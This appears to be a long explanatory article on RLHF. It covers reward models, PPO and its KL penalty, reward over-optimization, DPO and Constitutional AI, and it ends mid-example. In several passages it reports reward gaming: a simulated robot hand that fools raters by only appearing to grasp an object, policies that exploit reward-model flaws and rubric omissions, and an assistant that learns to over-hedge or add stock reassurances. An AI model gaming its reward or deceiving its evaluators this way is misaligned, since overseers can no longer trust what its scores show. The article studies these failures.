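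These corrections would not help with the two firm groups, and could make matters worse. All of them keep a single set of scores, so the 40 people who always choose B look like poor raters of A even though they are perfectly consistent, and the model may give their choices less weight.

Another approach is to let the scores depend on who is asking. General reward models do not do this very well yet. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well they predict individual users' preferences, and even the best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every domain. Larger models did not always do better. An InternLM reward model with 7 billion weights beat the 20-billion-weight version in all three domains.

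Developers also cannot use better statistics to decide whose preferences to estimate. Liu and colleagues list four options: the average rater, a particular group, each individual, and some compromise that protects against bad outcomes. These options lead to different answers in the 60/40 case, and the developer has to choose among them.

### What a preference does not establish

Raters can prefer a false answer to a true one. A person who doesn't know who governs South Africa might well choose the wrong answer "Jacob Zuma" because it is short and direct. Raters can check a summary against the post it summarises, but few can check every claim in an answer about medicine or law. Anthropic's researchers did not focus on honesty in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), because they believed that other techniques might train it better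 than human feedback alone. Their models still improved on tests of honesty.

OpenAI's 2017 account describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. This fooled the raters, who honestly reported which clip looked better. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

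A comparison also doesn't record whether the person approved of either answer. Someone who finds both answers useless can still say which is worse, and the comparison looks the same as one between two excellent answers. Training uses only the difference between the answers' scores, so a reward model can't learn from comparisons alone whether any of the answers was good enough to send.

A rater may also prefer an answer that is not in their interest. A man who asks whether a changing mole needs a doctor may prefer a reassuring answer, although being told to see one would serve him better. Stiennon and colleagues make a related point about YouTube, whose recommendations promoted clickbait because they optimised a simple measure that only roughly matched the designers' intent. Ouyang and colleagues' raters compared answers to customers' prompts, so the results would not affect the raters themselves.

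### How well reward models predict people

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model learned something about content, beyond a simple preference for length. When they swapped who did what to whom in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97 percent of the time. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it agreed with raters on 66.5 percent of pairs, about as often as raters agreed with each other. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

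Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose choices they had trained on. So the models had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared, although one company had picked all the raters with the same screening test.

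With an accuracy of 72 percent, these reward models may have had little room to improve. No predictor could reach 100 percent, because the raters themselves agreed on only about 73 percent of pairs. The highest possible accuracy lies somewhere between 73 and 84 percent, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested, about 84 percent of raters would have taken the majority side on each one, and a perfect predictor would be right 84 percent of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would be right 73 percent of the time.

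Later reward models' scores depend heavily on the test. *WildReward* (2026) lists results for two open reward models released in 2024. The tests include RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and PPE. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes PPE as measuring agreement with real human preferences separately from the ability to spot correct answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness |
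|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 63.6% | 61.9% |

Reward models that score highly on RewardBench predict real people's choices only 11 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Some of this shortfall must come from disagreement among the people, which no reward model can remove. Disagreement is a weaker explanation for the models' low scores on correctness, because those questions have right answers.

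It is also unclear how much a higher score on such tests improves the assistant. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a study of 49 real-world scenarios in which accuracy on pairs was only weakly related to how well aligned the resulting models were. *PEBS* cites rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 on a test of personalised preferences, where 1 would mean the better reward model always produced the better policy. *Probing Preference Representations* reports a strong correlation for its own six-part test, however, so the choice of test may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt, which is that developers measure accuracy on answers like those the raters compared, but training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the raters' data.

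## Training the model against the learned reward

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy against it, starting from a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model.

### One round of training

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took 512 customer prompts at a time. The policy wrote an answer to each, and the reward model scored each finished answer. The software then subtracted a penalty from the score if the policy was more likely than the supervised model to write that answer, and adjusted the policy's weights. The team repeated this for roughly 500 rounds, until the policy had written about 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

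The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. The software therefore raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer scored higher than expected and lowers it if the answer scored lower. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected reward from the text so far. If it predicted 1.2 and the answer scored 2.0, the tokens have an advantage of roughly 0.8.

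These scores belong to answers that the policy wrote before the update. If one update changes the policy a great deal, it will write quite different answers, and the old scores are a poor guide to those. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, deals with this by limiting how much the policy can gain from changing any token's probability in one round. For each token, it maximises

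min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)

where Â is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range.

Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the answer turned out well, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the answer turned out badly, lowering it helps only down to 0.08. The probability can still go past these limits, because every token's probability depends on the same weights, so a change made for one token affects the others.

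Taking the minimum lets training correct updates that went the wrong way. If the good token's probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, ρ is 0.5. The clipped term stays at 0.8Â, so on its own it would not push the probability back up. The minimum selects 0.5Â instead, which grows as the probability recovers. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a strict limit on how far the policy moves, which an earlier method enforced with more computation.

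### The objective and its penalty

PPO is a way of making updates. What the updates are meant to maximise is a separate matter, and for InstructGPT it was

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the answers y that the policy π generates for them, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second average is over passages z from the text used to pretrain GPT-3.

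The term with β is the KL penalty. It compares the probability of an answer under the policy with its probability under the supervised model, π_SFT. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write an answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and with OpenAI's β of 0.02 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.046. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the software can apply the penalty token by token.

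The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same supervised model, whereas PPO's clipping compares it with its own state at the start of the round. With clipping alone, hundreds of small steps could still take the policy far from the supervised model.

Staying close to that model matters because the reward model is more reliable there. Most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from supervised models, so the reward model had learned from answers of that kind. But the penalty can be too strong. When they tried different values of β on their smallest model, raters gave poor marks to the results at 0 and 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

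The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, as in pretraining. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at other tasks.

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 2. Leaving out the pretraining term, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

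starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 1, the three products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their total of 2.79 gives the probabilities.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Always writing C would get the highest reward, but it scores worse on the full objective. With β = 1, it gets a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The starting policy gets a reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The policy in the table gets a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

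At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so the reward minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. For A this is 0 − log(0.18/0.5), for B it is 1 − log(0.29/0.3), and for C it is 2 − log(0.53/0.2). With unrounded probabilities, all three come to about 1.03. Solving this equality for the probabilities gives the exponential formula.

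If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the best policy multiplies its odds against the other by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, the factor would be e⁵⁰, and the best policy would write almost only C. Training is unlikely to reach that policy in 500 rounds, so the result depends on when developers stop as well as on β.

The starting probabilities give only limited protection against a bad reward. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two ordinary answers each start with a probability of 0.49 and a third with 0.02. The third is the least acceptable, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. By the formula, it becomes more likely than an ordinary answer once its reward is higher by more than about 3.2 times β, since log(0.49/0.02) is 3.2. It stays rare if β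 is large, but the policy writes it almost every time if β is small enough. The reward could have looked quite good before training, because it ranked the two common answers correctly.

### Performance lost on other tasks

Ouyang and colleagues tested the largest models on public datasets, with worked examples in the prompt. The scores below run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

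| Task | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning, γ = 0 | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a paragraph ends (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

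Training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at other tasks, such as translation. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. It gives customers who need translation a reason to keep the older model.

Adding pretraining text recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. OpenAI used eight passages for every answer the policy wrote, with γ at 27.8, and this roughly doubled the training time. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, and the final InstructGPT scored 15.2, so reinforcement learning was not the only stage that lowered performance.

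As an alternative, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier model. They tested it on the smallest model, measuring the penalty from GPT-3 itself. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers the policy writes to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles, say, a passage about census figures, whereas pretraining text includes many kinds of documents.

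### InstructGPT against GPT-3

In their 2022 experiment, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote nearly 90% of the fine-tuning prompts. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers and needed no human labels. The team trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a reward model with 6 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable.

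On customers' requests, raters preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71 percent of the time. They preferred even the smallest version to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had not had this training.

InstructGPT was generally more accurate than GPT-3, but this is harder to credit to the reward. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. As the reader of Goldberg's post pointed out, though, the models trained only on demonstrations did this even less often, so reinforcement learning can't explain the improvement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did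 slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. This advantage disappeared when the prompt made no such request. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, as expected from a model that follows instructions better. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

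Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from what the raters had rewarded. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there were too many factors to predict the result accurately, and listed several. OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned to score hedged answers highly, even when the correct answer is obvious.

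### InstructGPT against instruction tuning

FLAN and T0 were earlier projects that trained models on public datasets rewritten as instructions. To compare that approach with their own, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each project's datasets. They then measured how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a common baseline, the same GPT-3 fine-tuned on OpenAI's demonstrations.

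| Model | Preferred to the baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 26.8% |

Human comparisons explain only part of the gap between 73 and 30 percent. The baseline, FLAN and T0 models all started from the same base model and learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, yet raters chose the baseline over each of the other two at least 70 percent of the time. That preference must come mainly from the data, since OpenAI's demonstrations were much closer to what customers asked for.

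The 73.4 percent figure is better evidence for the later stages, because InstructGPT and the baseline both learned from OpenAI's demonstrations and only InstructGPT was then trained with the reward model and reinforcement learning. But InstructGPT also had more human data, since the comparisons added judgements on many more prompts. Nobody tested whether the baseline would have done as well if the hours spent on comparisons had gone into writing more demonstrations.

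If one score per model explained the raters' choices, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, these win rates would imply that InstructGPT beat the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, it won 78 percent of the time against the FLAN model and 79 percent against the T0 model. Both margins are large, but smaller than the two steps suggest when taken separately.

The test also favoured InstructGPT. The prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data, but those customers had been using the same site, and many had written their prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. Most of the judges had also produced training data. FLAN and T0 had neither advantage. In checks by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the other judges did, and results were similar on prompts that customers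 had written for GPT-3. The final evaluation also asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas in training helpfulness had come first. But the new contractors came from the same hiring companies as the original ones, and the checks are better evidence about the comparison with GPT-3 than about the comparison with FLAN and T0.

So the experiment supports the claim that, for the open-ended requests OpenAI's customers were making in 2021 and 2022, training on similar requests and then on comparisons produced answers that paid raters liked much better. It doesn't show that InstructGPT was better at the tasks FLAN and T0 were built for. Ouyang and colleagues say that a model meant to follow the broadest range of instructions would be trained on both kinds of data.

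### When the score rises and quality falls

Past some point in training, the learned score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring this with people is expensive, because following quality closely through training takes a great many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-weight model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers against one of these smaller models and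 checked them with the gold one.

They did this with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest learned score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it changes which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting policy, equal to log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

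In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The first formula peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that would make the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the scores well.

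Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The researchers compared only two sizes of policy. The larger one gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. Choosing answers with higher scores then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of learned score brings only half a point of quality on average, but quality still keeps rising.

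Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy moves away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data. They had observed this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up.

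In these experiments the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. The learned score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. This result can be reconciled with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues got with β at 0, because in a run of fixed length a policy without a penalty goes further and may pass its peak. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

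### Later work on over-optimization

The same pattern appears beyond PPO and GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning still fitted the results, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

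Overoptimization also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent on a separate medical test at about step 240. By step 600 that score had fallen, while its training score had risen to 72 percent. A model trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak.

Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes too far in concluding that too much training against any flawed score will eventually reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. This model still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its score does no harm, however long the selection continues. The same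 paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect on quality depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training makes more common, and developers can't tell this from the average size of the errors.

How far it is worth going depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

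√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is the smaller of the two, letting the policy move further helps. When log M is smaller, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimization, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold reward model of 70 billion weights, learned ones of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A fit based on the square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak score. This fit implies very slow returns, since increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent. The exact form is less certain than the slowness, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest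 model almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They also used simulated preferences and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and leave tests with human preferences and a policy in training to future work.

Developers can also try to improve the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several proposals, including combining the scores of several reward models. This helps when the models' errors differ, but Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found that it only reduces the problem.

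Another remedy is to pause training now and then, have raters compare the policy's latest answers, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. The reward model then learns about the kinds of answer the policy has started to write. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69·b·d and the third another 0.41·b·d, so the gains shrink with each round. The survey on reward hacking reports a similar result from experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

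New comparisons help only with errors that raters can see. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so their results don't cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

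## Direct preference optimization, AI feedback and written principles

RLHF as OpenAI ran it needs a reward model, a value function and a policy that generates new answers throughout training, which is slow. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO, that avoids most of this by training the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

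### The derivation

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If π_ref is the reference model, usually the supervised one, the best policy for a reward r is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total you divide by to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β = 1, it was 2.79. For a real prompt, nobody can calculate it, because the sum covers every answer the model could write.

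Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

So anyone who had the best policy could recover the reward from it, apart from the unknown Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

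This formula predicts raters' choices from the policy's own probabilities. Developers put the policy they are training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjust its weights to reduce

L(θ) = −average of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where y_w is again the answer the rater chose and y_l the one they rejected.

The three answers A, B and C provide a check. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.53 and lowered that of A from 0.5 to 0.18. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A (calculated before rounding). The difference is 2, which is the gap between their rewards. With β = 0.5, the logarithms are 1.39 and −2.61, and half their difference is again 2. With β = 1, log Z is 1.03, and adding it to each answer's logarithm gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

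Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the formula predicts an even split on every pair. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the probability the formula currently gives to the wrong order. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 for a pair scored in the right order by two points, and 0.88 for a pair scored in the wrong order by two points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

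### What stored comparisons leave out

DPO learns only from answers that someone has already compared. Suppose raters compared A with C many times but never saw B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, and it is lowest when that ratio is about 2.96. The best policy has this ratio, but so does a policy that gives A a probability of 0.01, C about 0.03 and B the remaining 0.96. Both have the same loss, even though the second policy lowers the probability of C, the answer raters preferred, from 0.2 to about 0.03.

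With PPO, a policy like that would write B nearly every time. The reward model would then score B, and the KL penalty would be about 1.0, compared with 0.32 for the best policy. The reward model has no comparisons involving B either, so its score is a guess and could be far too high. But if the score is reasonable, the penalty keeps the policy from shifting so far toward B.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that any policy PPO can reach from a set of comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minima that the KL penalty would exclude. Real training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, so it may never get near those other minima.

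Xu and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice by using safety comparisons to train Llama 2 7B, which had already been fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. A separate model classified 55.4 percent of the DPO version's answers as safe, against 99.5 percent for PPO. The answers in the comparison data were unlike those the model would have written. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from that data, which reduced the mismatch, DPO reached 71.8 percent.

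They then had the model write new answers, used a reward model to label them, and ran DPO on the result. After three rounds, 99.9 percent of the model's answers were safe, though they were still much less helpful than PPO's. This variant requires the reward model and newly written answers that DPO was meant to avoid.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO worked better than PPO. In their most controlled test, a model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which favored positive reviews. At every distance from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the PPO model's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58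 percent of comparisons. No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion weights.

But PPO is easy to run badly. In Xu and colleagues' tests on beginners' programming problems, a standard version of PPO cut the share of problems solved from 38.6 percent to 18.0 percent. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4 percent. Some of the early results favoring DPO may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model for their dialogue test and couldn't get it to beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model without PPO training.

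With the adjustments, PPO did better than DPO. In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, with the rest ties. On competition programming problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2 to 22.4 percent, while DPO reduced it to zero and the model wrote a lot of meaningless code. For these problems, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO could use test results on the model's own programs, so the gap reflects the value of a good checker as much as the difference between the algorithms.

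*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest comparison, because it applies both methods to the same 13-billion-weight starting model and the same preference data. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the starting model scored 56.8.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, from the web | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, volunteers' choices | 54.7 | 55.9 |
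| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic, each quality scored separately | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset in the comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding, safety and reasoning but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with over six points between the best and worst for either method. Training with DPO on the choices of Chatbot Arena's volunteers lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, apparently because the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. None of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO changed the model's score for factual knowledge by more than about a point.

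A theoretical paper, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why the experiments disagree. It shows that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the policy network can't represent the best policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the reverse is true. InstructGPT might have been an example of the second case, since its reward model had 6 billion weights and its policy had 175 billion.

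When data is limited, training a reward model can work better than DPO. In an example that Shi and colleagues constructed, the reward depends on only k of an answer's d features, which may be sparser than real preferences. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about k log d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, k log d is about 92, so DPO would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

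### Constitutional AI

DPO simplifies training once the comparisons have been made, while Anthropic worked on how to make them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply it.

The researchers began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. In the same conversation, the researchers asked the model to identify how its last reply was harmful, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against hacking. The model revised each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn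 at random.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt for comparison. A second model, the feedback model, received a principle and a multiple-choice question with the two answers as options A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probabilities that the feedback model gave to A and B. If these were 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training on the probabilities worked much better than training on only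 the winner.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two answers, it almost always gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent, and the assistant trained on these choices gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the target difference between the two answers' scores to at most 0.41.

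The rest was ordinary RLHF. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the policy was trained using the reward model's scores.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the models judged the constitutional ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave.

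The test favoured the model trained on AI labels, though. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human labels used for the rival model came from an earlier project, where crowdworkers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. A model trained on human labels collected under the new instruction would have been a better comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a model's labels can replace people's for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they are better.

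The details also give some reason to doubt that the model followed the principles closely. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping the critique step made no noticeable difference. Using more principles didn't improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores either. With too much training, the assistant began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts, because it was over-optimized for a score that no person had set directly.

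The process still relied on a good deal of human judgement. People made all the comparisons about helpfulness, including those used to train the assistant that wrote the first drafts. The researchers chose the principles, in a way they admit was ad hoc, and wrote worked examples for the models to follow. A phrase like "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" also gives little guidance by itself, so the feedback model has to interpret it using what it learned in training, largely from text written by people.

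Bai and colleagues argue that a list of principles is still more open than RLHF, because nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of labels. They are right about the aims, since anyone can dispute a published principle. But how the feedback model applied the principles in 182,831 cases is about as hard to summarise as the raters' choices were. Bai and colleagues also warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made.

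### Behaviour documents and checklists

Developers have since published much longer documents about how their assistants should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and said that researchers and raters working on RLHF would use it as guidelines. Used this way, the document affects training through people's choices. One of its defaults was that the assistant should not try to change anyone's mind, so a rater who had read it might reject a persuasive answer they would otherwise have chosen.

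In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a more direct method of teaching models its safety policies. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model, also given the policy, grades the results. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the highly graded results with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model must learn to recall it. Reinforcement learning uses the second model's scores as the reward.

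In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for the behaviour it describes instead of just listing principles. The company said Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. A ranking in Anthropic's data may therefore now reflect a model's reading of its constitution, rather than a crowdworker's choice as it once would have.

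Checklists, or rubrics, are narrower, since each one can apply to a single prompt. A checklist for the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might give three points for saying that people travelled to the Moon, two for using only words a child would know and one for keeping to a few sentences. A grader, usually another language model, marks each item. An answer that is accurate and simple but too long gets five points out of six, or a reward of 0.83. Developers can see from the marks why an answer lost points, which they can't see from a comparison. But a checklist leaves out whatever its writer forgot, and the policy can exploit the omission, as happened with the medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*.

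### Preferences, rules and answers that a program can check

Suppose a parent asks an assistant to explain to a ten-year-old why 17 × 24 is 408, in under 100 words and without talking down to the child.

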